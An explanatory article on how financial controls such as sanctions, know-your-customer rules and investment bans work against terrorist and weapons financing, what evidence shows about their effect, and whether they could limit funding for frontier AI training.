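# Whether financial controls can restrict the funding of dangerous technology

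## What financial controls are and how their success is measured

A financial control is any rule that stops, sets conditions on or exposes the raising, moving or spending of money for a given activity. Governments use such rules against activities they cannot easily reach directly, because the people involved hide or another state protects them, and against lawful work they would rather not see funded. Most current controls date from the last four decades. States developed them against drug traffickers, applied them to terrorist groups after 2001, and then extended them to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. It is unclear whether they could also restrict frontier AI training, meaning the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Such training looks like a good target because it is expensive and has few funders, but it is an unusual one because financing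 it is lawful and profitable, and governments back it.

### Where governments can stop money

Any organisation that runs on money has to raise it, store it, move it to where the work happens and spend it. According to *From Lone Actors to Daesh*, a 2018 analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, terrorists will always need to raise, move and store funds and will find some way to do so, even as their methods change. Spending matters too, because the money has to buy explosives, centrifuge parts or computer chips, and the seller of those goods may be easier to watch than the buyer's bank account.

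The best stage at which to apply financial controls depends on how the target raises and moves its money. Al-Qaeda around 2001 needed supporters to send it money and then had to pass money on to its cells. It used banks, charities, couriers and hawala, a trust-based system in which a broker in one city takes in cash and a partner in another pays it out. A group like that is vulnerable while money is moving. Daesh (Islamic State) was much less vulnerable at that stage. At its height in 2015, it earned about $500 million from oil, according to a UN estimate that RUSI cites, and outside sources reportedly supplied only 1–2% of its budget. Freezing foreign donors' accounts would therefore have had little effect. Closing the market for its oil could hurt it, as could air strikes on the oil fields, though air strikes are not a financial control.

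The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has since changed its standards to cover such cases. FATF is the intergovernmental body that sets and assesses standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons programmes. Its main standard, the FATF (2012) Recommendations, applies to "funds or other assets", and in October 2016 FATF added oil and other natural resources to its definition of that term.

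### The main tools

The most familiar tool is the criminal offence. UN Security Council *Resolution 1373 (2001)* requires every state to make it a crime to provide or collect funds wilfully, with the intention or in the knowledge that they will serve terrorist acts. Police and prosecutors must enforce the law, and they need evidence of what the giver knew or intended. A conviction brings punishment and often confiscation. Knowledge is hard to prove because a terrorist financier often starts with clean money, whereas a money launderer starts with dirty money and tries to make it look clean. *The Fight against Terrorist Financing* (Clunan, 2006) describes most payments for an attack as "pre-crime", meaning spending on things such as food, lodging and transport that is legal until someone can link it to a criminal act. The Madrid bombers of 2004, for example, used mobile phones as detonators.

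Targeted financial sanctions freeze the assets of named people or organizations and forbid others to give them funds, without requiring a trial. A Security Council committee or a national ministry draws up the list, and every bank must check its customers and payments against it. If a name matches, the bank freezes the account and tells the authorities, without needing proof about any particular transaction. The owner keeps title to the money but cannot use it. The method fails when the target uses an unlisted name, and it can also freeze the wrong person's account. The United States pressed foreign banks to cooperate through Executive Order 13224 of September 2001, which allowed the Treasury to sanction banks at home or abroad that gave listed terrorists access to the financial system.

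Know-your-customer checks cover customers who are not on any list. A bank or other provider must establish who its customer is, who owns it and what the business is for, and then monitor whether its payments are consistent with that information. When they are not, the provider files a suspicious-transaction report with a government financial intelligence unit and must not tell the customer. The payment may well still go through. FATF has extended these duties to more types of firm, most notably in 2018 and 2019, when it added companies that exchange or hold crypto-assets.

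Investment bans make investors responsible for finding out what a company does before buying into it. If the ban covers the company's business, the investor must drop the deal, or sell the stake later and face a penalty. Some governments apply these rules to their own investors' deals abroad through outbound investment controls, which require only a report for some activities.

Conditions on public grants are the mildest financial control. A funding agency writes terms into the grant, and the recipient certifies that it has kept them. If the recipient breaks them, the agency withholds or reclaims the money. The terms apply only to the agency's own money, so a laboratory that finds a private donor can usually continue the restricted work.

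### Denial, cost and intelligence

A financial control can affect its target in three ways, and people who disagree about whether one "works" often have different effects in mind. It can deny the target funds, as when a bank freezes them or a frightened donor stops giving. It can make funds more expensive or slower to obtain, as when a group has to pay couriers or set up front companies. Or it can produce intelligence without restricting the money.

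Officials have usually aimed for less than their speeches promised. In September 2001 President George W. Bush promised to "starve the terrorists of funding". The staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, later judged it virtually impossible to cut off all money to al-Qaeda, and defended the controls by arguing that they raised the costs and risks of gathering and moving money. The case for using the controls to gather intelligence is at least as strong. Investigators found their first links between the hijackers and other conspirators in financial records. RUSI says such records can reveal associates, travel, locations and vehicle purchases, and argues that this information may be worth more than removing one financial node.

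These effects can conflict. When authorities freeze an account, the target learns that they have found it and stops using it. Matthew Levitt, a former US Treasury official, has said that governments commonly leave a known target off the list for diplomatic reasons or to protect intelligence or an ongoing investigation. RUSI argues that the choice between following money and freezing it should depend on the target. Governments can constrain a large organisation by cutting off its resources, but a small cell needs so little that the most they can hope to do with financial data is find its members.

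### How the system grew

The G7 summit created FATF in 1989, according to *FATF Publications*, a web page by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. The early concern was drug money. Clunan writes that until the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, governments treated terrorist money almost entirely as ordinary criminal finance or as a problem of state sponsors, whom they could pressure. In 1999 the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze the Taliban's assets because the Taliban hosted al-Qaeda (Resolution 1267). In 2000 it extended the freeze to Osama bin Laden and the associates whom a UN committee listed (Resolution 1333).

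Also in 1999, the UN General Assembly adopted the *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999). According to a U.S. Congress treaty document, it worked from a draft prepared by France, the United States and other G8 members. The preamble notes that the number and seriousness of terrorist acts "depend on the financing that terrorists may obtain". Much of what followed rests on this empirical claim, which the preamble states without evidence, as is usual in preambles.

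Only Botswana, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and the United Kingdom had ratified the convention by the time of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Seventeen days later, the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1373, set up a monitoring committee and gave states 90 days to report on what they had done, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). Resolution 1373 requires each state to identify its own targets, whereas Resolution 1267 relied on a UN list. FATF then issued special recommendations on terrorist financing, which eventually numbered nine, and merged them into its forty general recommendations in 2012.

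Financial controls were later extended to weapons programmes. In 2004 the Security Council's Resolution 1540 required states to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and the financing of such attempts. FATF's revised mandate of 2008 envisaged work on proliferation financing, which means raising, moving or providing money for these weapons and their delivery systems. FATF's *Declaration of the Ministers and Representatives of the Financial Action Task Force* later announced a new standard on it, now Recommendation 7, which obliges countries to carry out the asset freezes that the Security Council orders against weapons programmes. Since October 2020 countries and financial institutions have also had to assess the risk that someone will breach or evade those freezes. Recommendation 7 has no list of targets of its own, so its scope changes with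 the Council's decisions. FATF's *Re-application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* (2025) explains that the scope widened on 27 September 2025, when six earlier resolutions on Iran came back into force.

FATF evaluates how well countries apply its standards, but it cannot pass laws or freeze accounts. It also names countries with serious strategic deficiencies and calls for action to protect the financial system from them, as in the plenary outcomes it published in October (FATF, 2025). This pressure is better at getting laws passed than at getting them enforced. Clunan (2006) explained that each state bears the burden of enforcement at home, where banks, charities and casinos object, while everyone shares the benefit, so states tend to adopt the rules and then neglect them. This is consistent with FATF's later assessments, in which 69% of 194 jurisdictions had major or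 structural deficiencies in pursuing terrorist financing cases, according to *The evolving threat of terrorist financing*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

### Counting what governments do and counting what changes

Governments mostly publish output measures, which count what the controllers do, such as names listed, sums frozen, reports filed and laws passed. Outcome measures track what happens to the activity being targeted, such as whether there are fewer attacks or a weapons programme slows.

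In *(Mis)Measuring Success in Countering the Financing of Terrorism*, Eckert and Biersteker tracked the two measures the US government favoured in the years after 2001, the number of names listed and the amount of money frozen. President Bush began the campaign on 24 September 2001 by freezing the assets of eleven individuals, thirteen groups and three charities, and regular announcements followed. Paul O'Neill, then Treasury Secretary, later said of the method, "We just listed out as many of the usual suspects as we could". The reported total of frozen assets rose from $4 million after a month to $112 million after a year and $147 million by January 2005. Eckert and Biersteker found no higher figure in later government documents.

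The total is unreliable. It probably included money that states had frozen under Resolution 1267 before the attacks, and it seems not to have fallen when the United States returned Taliban funds to the new Afghan government. A progress report from September 2003 gave nearly $200 million in one place and $136.7 million in another. Some officials said that $36 million in al-Qaeda funds had been frozen in the United States, but the Treasury's sanctions office put the figure at $11.3 million at the end of 2007. Much of the total's growth came from listing more organisations, including groups tied to Hamas and Hezbollah, and gave no information about al-Qaeda. Counts of states with asset-freezing laws were also unreliable. UN monitors reported in 2004 that all but three member states had a legal basis for freezing assets, but when they looked again, they found a clear one in only 117 of the 140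 states that had reported.

The measure that matters for denial is the interception rate, the share of an actor's funds that controls seize, freeze or block. Even if the sums had been right, nobody outside al-Qaeda could have calculated this rate, because they didn't know the group's income. A small frozen sum might mean that enforcement had failed, that the group had stopped using banks, or that donors had been scared off. The UN monitors complained that the frozen total leaves out the deterrent effect on donors.

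Filling the gap with unreliable figures can be worse than having none. In an earlier book, Eckert and Biersteker repeated a claim that al-Qaeda spent about 10% of its income on operations. They got it from an Australian prosecutor, and when they traced it back, it appeared to come from a graphic in a 2002 report that had no references. A US congressional research paper had relied heavily on the same report.

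Governments prefer outputs because they are politically useful and quick to produce. Eckert and Biersteker name four purposes of controls on terrorist financing: prevention, deterrence, intelligence and "political utility", which means showing resolve and progress to the public. Listings and freezes serve the last purpose well. A government can produce them on its own within days, while outcomes take years and much of the evidence about them is secret. By mid-2002 the easy freezes were over, and Kenneth Dam, the Deputy Treasury Secretary, said that public listings would no longer dominate. Officials began to speak of isolating terrorists and deterring donors. These may well be the right aims, but outsiders could not check whether they were being met, and hardly anyone pressed the officials. Congress did not make the administration account for its numbers, and the 9/11 Commission's follow-up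 project gave the effort an A-minus, its highest grade, without explaining why.

Outcome measures can also mislead. Vice President Dick Cheney took the absence of attacks in the United States after 2001 as proof of success, while the scholar Ibrahim Warde complained that officials had stopped judging themselves by whether acts of terror declined. Eckert and Biersteker find both standards unreasonable. Large attacks are rare and have many causes, so a decade without one is little evidence of whether bank rules work. Eckert and Biersteker would accept a mix of evidence, including terrorist groups' statements about their money troubles, what prosecutions reveal about evasion, and more published cases in which financial intelligence stopped a plot. This approach is sensible, but none of that evidence shows what would have happened without the controls.

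### Hidden groups, states and lawful organisations

How serious these problems are depends on the target. The authorities may not know the members or budget of a hidden group, such as a terrorist cell, and most of the work is finding them. A state that wants a nuclear weapon is easy to identify, and inspections, tests and satellite images show outsiders some of its progress. But it can tax its people and run its own banks, so foreign controls mainly affect its purchases and earnings abroad.

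Lawful organisations, such as university laboratories and technology companies, have known addresses and often audited accounts, so their money is comparatively easy to find. But a government has no legal ground for stopping it, because the organisations have committed no offence and are not on a sanctions list. Other funders also remain free to pay them. Companies that train frontier AI models are in this category.

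They also offer an outcome that outsiders can at least estimate in numbers, which counter-terrorism officials never had. That outcome would be the size of the training runs that still take place, whereas a count of blocked investments would be another output measure. The usual measure of size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication.

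## When a loss of funds stops an activity

Taking an actor's money stops a planned activity only if too little is left to pay for it. A rich group could carry on after a government seized most of its funds, while losing even a small part could end a project that had barely enough money.

### How much money controls must take

A simple model shows how much controls have to take. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from no published study. Let C be the cost of the activity, W the money the actor has available for it, s the interception rate, and R any replacement funds, meaning money the actor obtains from other sources once it has lost the first. The activity can go ahead if

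(1 − s)W + R ≥ C

The left side is the money the actor has after controls remove some of its funds and it replaces what it can. Controls therefore prevent the activity only if s is greater than (W + R − C) / W, which means they have to remove more than the actor's surplus.

Suppose a group with $1 million plans an attack that costs $10,000 and has no replacement funds. It can lose $990,000 and still pay for the attack, so controls must take more than 99% of its money to stop it. Suppose instead that a project costs $10 billion and its backers have $12 billion. They have only $2 billion to spare, so controls that take 17% of their money will stop the project. If the backers can raise another $3 billion elsewhere, controls must take 42% of the original $12 billion. If they can raise the full $10 billion elsewhere, the project can continue even if controls take all $12 billion.

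Whether a loss of funds stops an activity depends more on how much spare money its backers have than on what it costs, so an expensive activity is not always easier to stop than a cheap one. A company with $100 billion could lose 90% of it and still pay for a $10 billion project. A cell with $11,000 could not carry out a $10,000 attack if it lost a tenth of its money.

Al-Qaeda's budget was far larger than the cost of its attacks. *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2007) cites estimates of $16 million to just under $50 million a year for the part of the budget that the group's leaders managed centrally. Of the 23 international attacks attributed to the group since 1995, only those of September 2001 seem to have cost even 1% of a year's budget. The Bali bombing of 2002 cost at most $35,000. A group with $16 million could lose 99.7% of it and still pay for an attack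 of that size. This comparison overstates the surplus somewhat, because a group also has to pay for salaries, camps and safe houses, which the usual estimates of an attack's cost leave out.

Even so, the people who carry out attacks often run short of money. Ramzi Yousef, who led the bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993, testified that he could not afford the materials for a larger bomb. His van could carry over 4,000 pounds, and the bomb weighed about 1,500. At the time, al-Qaeda's businesses in Sudan were earning enough to support thousands of followers, but Yousef's cell could spend only the money that had reached New York.

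Shapiro and Siegel attribute such shortages to theft inside the group. In their model, a leader gives money to a middleman, who passes it on to the attackers and can keep some for himself. The leader cannot audit him closely without endangering the group's secrecy, so he sees only whether the attack succeeds, and he can punish the middleman mainly by no longer using him. A similar problem arose in al-Qaeda. In February 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, its second-in-command, wrote to a cell in Yemen to complain about its accounts. The cell had received $22,301, spent 45% of it on salaries and made loans without asking him. He thought that only a negligible part had helped the group's activities, and the man he rebuked quit the network.

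A leader with plenty of money can tolerate some theft. As his budget shrinks, the money left after skimming eventually buys so small a chance of success that he would rather spend it on something else. In Shapiro and Siegel's simulations, the chance of a successful attack then falls abruptly, in some cases from about 80% to a low level. Attacks may therefore stop while the group can still afford them, which the simple condition above does not allow for. Seizures may also seem useless for a long time and then have a large effect, so a government that judges them by the number of attacks could give up too early.

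It is hard to know how far to trust this finding. Shapiro and Siegel had no data on how spending affects an attack's chance of success, and they chose arbitrary values for the two parameters that govern this effect. Their model also applies only to groups with a chain of command. Local people initiated the bombings in London, Madrid and Casablanca, and some of them handled both the logistics and the attack, so middlemen had less opportunity to steal.

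### Why large projects are easier to see

Controls cannot take money that nobody has noticed. Large projects are easier to notice because they involve more payments, and each payment gives a bank or a supplier a chance to become suspicious. If each of n transactions has a probability p of exposing the project, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that no transaction is detected. If p is 0.1%, the chance of detecting at least one is about 1% for ten transactions, passes 50% at just under 700, and is over 99% for 5,000.

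The formula assumes that transactions are independent, meaning that the chance of detecting one doesn't depend on whether the others are detected. Real payments often aren't independent. If the project sends its 5,000 payments through ten front companies, and the banks look closely at each company only when it opens its account, the authorities have ten chances to detect the project instead of 5,000. The probability of detection then falls back to about 1%, which makes the front companies worth their cost.

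A very small p can also offset a very large n. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, applies the same formula to the number of people who share a secret. He used exposed scandals to estimate the chance that any one participant reveals the secret in a given year. For PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, he assumed that 30,000 people knew about it and that it stayed secret for six years. This gives a chance of about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a secret shared by 5,000 people has about a 2% chance of coming out in any year. Grimes chose his figures to favour the secret-keepers, so the true rate for PRISM was probably higher. But he could study only secrets that somebody eventually exposed, and better-kept ones would give lower rates.

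Detection matters little for a company that trains AI models openly, because the company announces its own data centres and funding rounds. Detection would become important only if a law limited training and a company tried to hide some of its training.

### Why the number of funders matters

Where a government cannot seize money, it may try to persuade funders to withhold it. Suppose each possible funder has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others, and any one of them could pay for the whole activity. With three funders, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9³, or 73%. With 20 funders, it is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the activity goes ahead 88% of the time, even though an average of 18 funders refuse. To get the same 73% chance with 20 funders, a government would have to raise each one's probability of refusing from 90% to over 98%.

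Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse the same problem for any action that one member of a group can take alone. In one of their hypothetical examples, each of twenty countries can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and acts, and the temperature drops for everyone.

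In their model, every agent wants what is best for all, but each makes a random error in judging the action's value. If the action's harm equals the typical size of these errors, a single agent will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. Investors in a profitable company have a further reason to fund the activity, because they earn a return whether or not it is good for anyone else.

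The assumption that funders decide independently is doubtful here too. Lenders watch one another, and a refusal by a well-known bank may deter the rest. A law that binds every funder also makes them refuse together, which is the main advantage of a general ban over persuading funders one at a time. But a ban usually applies only within the country that passes it, so foreign funders can still decide for themselves.

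Having many possible funders also helps an activity less when no single funder can pay for it. If the project in the example needs money from at least three of the 20, its chance of going ahead falls from 88% to about 32%. If it needs all of them, one refusal ends it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this last case as the same problem in reverse, citing the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. High cost can therefore help a government by forcing the actor to win over several funders instead of one, an effect that the feasibility condition does not show.

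### Cheaper versions of the activity

So far we have assumed that the activity has a fixed cost, but an actor who cannot afford the original plan may choose a cheaper one. Yousef lacked the money for the bomb he had planned, so he built a smaller one, which killed six people and injured more than a thousand.

Terrorists may respond to new defences by switching to other kinds of attack, which economists call substitution. The best-known evidence is in Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), which used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to examine how different kinds of international attack rose and fell after governments introduced new defences. It found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Stronger embassies led in the long run to fewer sieges and more assassinations. Enders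 later described the shift away from hijackings as one for one, in Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article. A summary of a systematic review from Public Safety Canada is more cautious. It found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures and concludes only that metal detectors may have displaced attacks.

Metal detectors make one kind of attack harder but leave a group's budget alone, so the group has a reason to switch to another kind. Freezing the group's assets leaves it with less to spend on everything. Enders makes this distinction in the University of Alabama's *Look for Reduction in Terrorist Attacks, but Expect More Deadly Incidents*, where he calls the loss of resources an "income effect". He told Bocchino that going after resources hinders every form of attack, and that such policies had been the most successful.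 The evidence for the second claim is thin. Davis points out in *Measuring the Impact of Counter-Terrorism Financing Legislation on Terrorist Activity* that Enders and Sandler proposed in 2002 that freezing al-Qaeda's assets would make all attacks harder, but did not test it.

Davis, whose regressions link laws against terrorist financing to fewer attacks, explains the income effect with a budget line, which economists use to show what a consumer can afford. A group divides its money between ordinary goods, such as food and shelter, and "terrorist" goods, such as weapons and secure communications. The line marks every combination that uses up the money. If weapons become more expensive, the line tilts, and the group gets fewer of them for each meal it gives up. If controls take part of the group's income, the line moves inward, and the group has to spend less overall. In Davis's diagram,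 it then buys fewer terrorist goods.

Groups that spend less on attacks do not necessarily carry out fewer attacks or kill fewer people. A group that loses half of a $100,000 budget can no longer mount a $100,000 attack, but it can still mount five that cost $10,000 each. Davis expects seizures to push groups towards cheaper tactics, and this shift to reduce both attacks and casualties. The shift is plausible, but the reduction depends on how deadly the cheaper tactics are. Sandler, Arce and Enders, in *Second Copenhagen Consensus*, put the material cost of a suicide attack at as little as $150 and the average death toll at twelve. The group with $1 million could afford such an attack until it had lost more than 99.98% of its money.

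Controls on moving money can change where a group attacks. *Supplement to "Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks"* (Limodio, 2022) models local cells that raise money and decide how much to send to the central organisation. When transfers become more expensive or more likely to fail, the cells send less and spend more on attacks nearby. A control can therefore weaken the central organisation and any large operation it was planning, while increasing local violence.

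Difficulty in moving money may also explain a pattern that Davis tentatively attributes to financial controls. Between 2014 and 2016, lone actors were behind half of the 75 Daesh-linked plots against Western countries. Daesh had oil income at the time, so a lack of money can hardly explain its choice of cheap plots. It may have found it hard to send money and trained people to the West, or it may have found that cheap plots worked.

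Substitution weakens a control more when the cheaper version can do more. A state with half the money it needs for its first nuclear weapon has to wait or find the rest before it can build one. An AI company that loses half its funds can train a smaller model straight away, and because training costs fall over time, it may later be able to afford the model it first planned. The feasibility condition is therefore close to a yes-or-no test for a first nuclear weapon, while for AI training it sets an upper limit on the size of the model.

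### Cost, funders and backing

Three properties affect whether a loss of funds stops an activity. The activity's cost, compared with the actor's wealth, determines how much money controls must remove. The number of funders affects how easily the actor can replace that money. Legal or state backing affects whether anyone has the power to take the money, and whether a government will make up the loss. People often distinguish "decentralised" threats such as terrorism, which financial controls supposedly cannot stop, from "concentrated" ones such as nuclear weapons, which they supposedly can. This distinction treats these properties as one, although they can occur in almost any combination.

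| Activity | Cost | Possible funders | Legal or state backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb plot by a local cell | Low | Very many, including the plotters | None |
| Daesh at its height in 2015 | High | Few foreign donors, but many buyers of its oil | None, though it governed territory |
| National nuclear weapons programme | High | Usually one, the state itself | Backed by its own state, often under sanctions from others |
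| University research that a public agency will not fund | Often modest | Several public and private bodies | Lawful |
| Frontier AI training | Very high | Few | Lawful, and backed by governments |

A nuclear weapons programme and frontier AI training are similar in cost and number of funders. But foreign controls mainly reach a weapons programme's dealings abroad, whereas an AI company raises money from investors whom its home government could regulate directly. If that government banned funding the training, it would have much more power over the money than foreign governments have over a weapons programme's. Without such a law, the interception rate is zero, however expensive the training is and however few funders it has.

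## What controls on terrorist financing have achieved

Controls on terrorist financing have probably constrained organisations that pay salaries and send money across borders, but they have done little to stop people who pay for their own attacks. The first claim has less support than the second, because nobody has separated the effect of the controls from that of everything else governments did against terrorism after 2001. The evidence is a careful study of money and attacks in Pakistan, a much weaker comparison of countries, and descriptions of how attackers paid for their plots.

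### Attacks that cost very little

The 9/11 Commission put the cost of the attacks of September 2001 at $400,000 to $500,000. Most other large attacks have cost far less. *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks* (Limodio, 2022) lists estimates that UN monitors published in 2004: $50,000 or less for the truck bombings of two US embassies in East Africa in 1998, $10,000 or less for the attack on the warship USS Cole in 2000, less than $40,000 for the Istanbul bombings of 2003, and about $10,000 for the Madrid train bombings of 2004.

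These figures are rough. For example, the monitors' upper limit for the 2002 Bali bombing is $50,000, while Shapiro and Siegel's is $35,000. Like the estimates discussed earlier, the figures also leave out the cost of running the organisation behind the attack.

The best data on small cells come from Europe. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) uses court documents and media reports to trace the money of 40 cells that had plotted attacks in Western Europe. Three quarters of the plots are estimated to have cost less than $10,000. The most common source of money was the members' own salaries and savings, and half the cells raised all their money themselves. Only one in four received money from an international organisation such as al-Qaeda.

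The money also rarely passed through the channels that worried governments most after 2001. Investigators could trace money to Islamic charities in very few of the plots, and the hawala broker network seems to have played no direct part in financing the cells. Oftedal calls the cells' financial activities "remarkably ordinary". A bank has no reason to report a customer who receives wages and rents a van.

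Oftedal also found that outside support became less common over time, while more cells funded themselves legally. She thinks stricter financial controls may partly explain this change. If so, the controls made it harder for al-Qaeda to pay for attacks in Europe, but they also made plots harder for the police to detect. But al-Qaeda had other reasons to send less money, including the loss of its base in Afghanistan.

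Her sample can't settle the matter, because it contains only cells that got as far as plotting an attack. If controls had stopped some expensive plots before they formed, those plots would be missing from the data, leaving mostly cheap ones. The data would look much the same if expensive plots had always been rare and the controls had achieved nothing.

Peter Neumann, a terrorism scholar at King's College London, made the best-known case against the controls in *Don't Follow the Money*, a 2017 article in Foreign Affairs. He argued that governments were looking for terrorist money in the international banking system, even though attacks cost little and most of the money never entered it. Daesh, for instance, raised its funds from the territory it held. Others had made similar arguments long before, including Loretta Napoleoni, whom Davis cites. She wrote in 2006 that the rules adopted after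 2001 were obsolete because small local attacks were now paid for with legally obtained money that hardly moved.

This argument is convincing for small cells, but less so for organisations. Daesh could fund itself from the territory it held, but a group without territory may still need banks, donors or couriers.

### The share of criminal money that controls intercept

Critics also point to how little money the authorities catch. Ronald Pol, who studies money-laundering policy, estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering rules intercept about 0.1% of criminal funds. If the rate for terrorist money were similar, seizures alone would stop almost nothing. In the earlier examples with a large project, controls had to take 17% of the money even in the most favourable case.

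Pol warns that the underlying data are poor and that his result is not definitive. The total is a guess because criminals do not report their income, and the amount seized is uncertain because countries count seizures differently. Most of the total comes from crimes such as drug dealing and fraud. Terrorist money is a tiny part of it and often comes from legal sources, so the rate for terrorist groups could be higher or lower.

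A more basic objection to the interception rate is that it leaves out deterrence, as UN monitors said of the total of frozen assets. Suppose a group receives $10 million a year from donors, then loses $5 million of it because some donors fear prosecution and stop giving. The authorities have seized nothing, so the interception rate is zero. A low rate therefore shows that governments take little money from people who still handle it, but not how many people have stopped. Nobody has a good estimate of that number, so defenders of the controls can't assume it is large.

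### A natural experiment in Pakistan

Economists would ideally observe what happens when some terrorist groups gain or lose money for reasons unrelated to anything else about them. Limodio found something close to this in how Pakistan collects Zakat, the charitable giving that Islam requires of those who can afford it.

Most countries leave Zakat to the individual, but Pakistan collects part of it through a levy on bank deposits. The levy applies only to Sunni Muslims, about 76% of the population. On the first day of Ramadan, the state takes 2.5% of the balance of each of their accounts above a threshold, set at the value of about 612 grams of silver at international prices. Officials announce the threshold two days before they collect the money.

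The threshold for payment has averaged about $250, so a family with $300 in the bank pays $7.50. If silver had been a third more expensive that week, the threshold would have been about $333, and the family would have paid nothing. Families exempted in this way tend to give more to charity themselves. Some of that money reaches terrorist groups, because several of them have had legal charities. Hafiz Saeed, a founder of the group Lashkar-e-Taiba, ran a charitable foundation until February 2018.

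The price of silver thus affects private giving in Sunni areas but should have little effect elsewhere. Silver is one of the most volatile metals, so its price is also hard to plan around. Sunnis have had the right to opt out of the levy since a Supreme Court ruling in 2000, but Limodio argues in his supplement that this made little difference. Opting out requires a stamped declaration signed by a notary and two witnesses, and few people know they can do it.

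Limodio first checked that donations follow the silver price. In a household survey, a rise from the average price of $9 an ounce to about $16 increased the average donation in Sunni areas from about $55 to $60. People in the middle third of the income distribution responded most, as expected, because poor people are always below the threshold and rich people always above it.

He then matched silver prices with more than 14,000 terrorist attacks in 1,750 cities from 1970 to 2018. In an average month, a city had a 0.75% chance of at least one attack. In the month when Ramadan began and the month after, the chance in Sunni-majority cities was 0.24 percentage points higher than otherwise expected, even at an average silver price. When silver was one standard deviation (about $7 an ounce) more expensive, the chance rose by another 0.48 points. There was no such difference in the months before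 Ramadan or after these two months.

Several further results suggest that money was the cause:

- The increase came mainly from bombings and armed assaults, which need expensive materials. Kidnappings and other cheaper attacks hardly changed.
- It was several times larger in areas where many charities dealt in cash, which is harder to trace than a bank transfer.
- Limodio followed 29 terrorist groups, 24 of them Sunni, and compared groups in the same city in the same month. When silver was expensive, the Sunni groups became more active than the others. A change in local policing or employment would not explain this, unless it affected Sunni groups in particular.
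- Eid al-Adha, another festival at which Muslims give to charity, showed no similar effect. Giving at that festival does not depend on silver.

The extra money did not seem to attract recruits. Limodio trained an algorithm to find recruitment messages among more than four million posts on six extremist-friendly forums, and the number of these messages did not rise with donations. Money had a stronger effect on attacks where recruitment was already high. During a Ramadan with expensive silver, the chance of an attack was 20% higher where recruitment was one standard deviation above average than where it was average. So a group apparently needs both people and money, and taking away money should matter most when the group has plenty of willing recruits.

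Extra donations in one city led to attacks in that city within two months, which would not happen if the groups could easily save money or send it wherever they liked. Limodio concludes that they find it costly to store and move funds. This supports one of the main claims for financial controls, that making transfers difficult affects what a group can do, although it may also encourage local cells to spend more on attacks nearby.

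### How much weight the Pakistani result can bear

The study shows what happened when groups received more money, but governments want to know what happens when they receive less. The effect does not appear to work in both directions. When Limodio divided silver prices into thirds, all the extra attacks came in the highest third, and attacks did not fall when silver was cheap. One possible reason is that the groups had enough money for their usual activities and used only unexpected income for additional attacks. If so, controls would have to remove more than the surplus before attacks declined, as in the feasibility condition.

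Limodio's margins of error may also be too narrow. The study has over a million observations, but its results rest on about 40 silver prices, because all cities face the same price in a given year and Pakistan has collected the levy only since about 1980. The margins of error allow for similarities between months in the same city, but not for the same price affecting every city at once.

The effect is also surprisingly large. Average donations rose by about 8%, while the chance of an attack rose by nearly two thirds of the normal monthly risk. Only about a third of Zakat donations go to charities, and most charities have nothing to do with terrorism. Perhaps the few that do received much more than the average, or perhaps a small sum was enough to pay for a bomb that a cell had already planned. Nobody can check either explanation, because the groups' income is unknown.

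Limodio also reports that the number of attacks rose by 2%, much less than the change in risk would suggest. This figure is best ignored because its size depends on a constant he chose. Most cities have no attacks in most months, and zero has no logarithm, so he adds 0.01 to the number of attacks before taking logarithms. Going from no attacks to one then raises the logarithm by about 4.6, and multiplying that by the 0.48-point increase in risk gives 2.2%, almost exactly his estimate. If he had added 1 instead, the same increase in risk would have come out as about 0.3%. He also reports that a different method, which needs no such constant, supports his results.

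A better summary would be an elasticity, the percentage change in attacks for each 1% change in funding. A 2018 draft of *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment and Attacks* (Limodio 2018) put it at 0.08, and another draft put it at 0.25. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, Limodio wrote that doubling terrorist financing leads to 25% more attacks and casualties. The main text of the published article gives no elasticity.

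The difference between the drafts would matter if cuts in funding worked like increases, although the evidence above suggests they don't. With an elasticity of 0.25, taking half of the groups' money would reduce attacks by about 16%, and halving the number of attacks would require taking about 94% of the money. With an elasticity of 0.08, taking half the money would reduce attacks by only 5%, and halving them would require taking more than 99.9%. Even with the higher elasticity, moderate seizures would reduce attacks only modestly, though that would still be a benefit.

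### Countries that joined the financing convention

Limodio studied money, but no government froze or blocked anything in his experiment. Davis tried to measure the effect of the controls themselves by asking whether countries had less terrorism after joining the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism.

Her data cover up to 190 countries from 1980 to 2018. She compares each country with itself before and after it signed. She uses the signing date as a stand-in for the date the country passed laws against terrorist financing, which she says states usually do within three months. She also controls for how autocratic a country is, the quality of its regulation, the money its citizens abroad send home, and its earlier attacks.

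Davis ran the model on two databases. The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) counts domestic and international attacks, while ITERATE counts only transnational attacks, which involve more than one country. In the GTD, Davis found 14% fewer attacks and 25% fewer deaths after countries signed the convention. In ITERATE, she found 64% fewer attacks and 49% fewer deaths. She suggests that the effect was larger for transnational terrorism because states designed the convention to address large attacks with cross-border funding.

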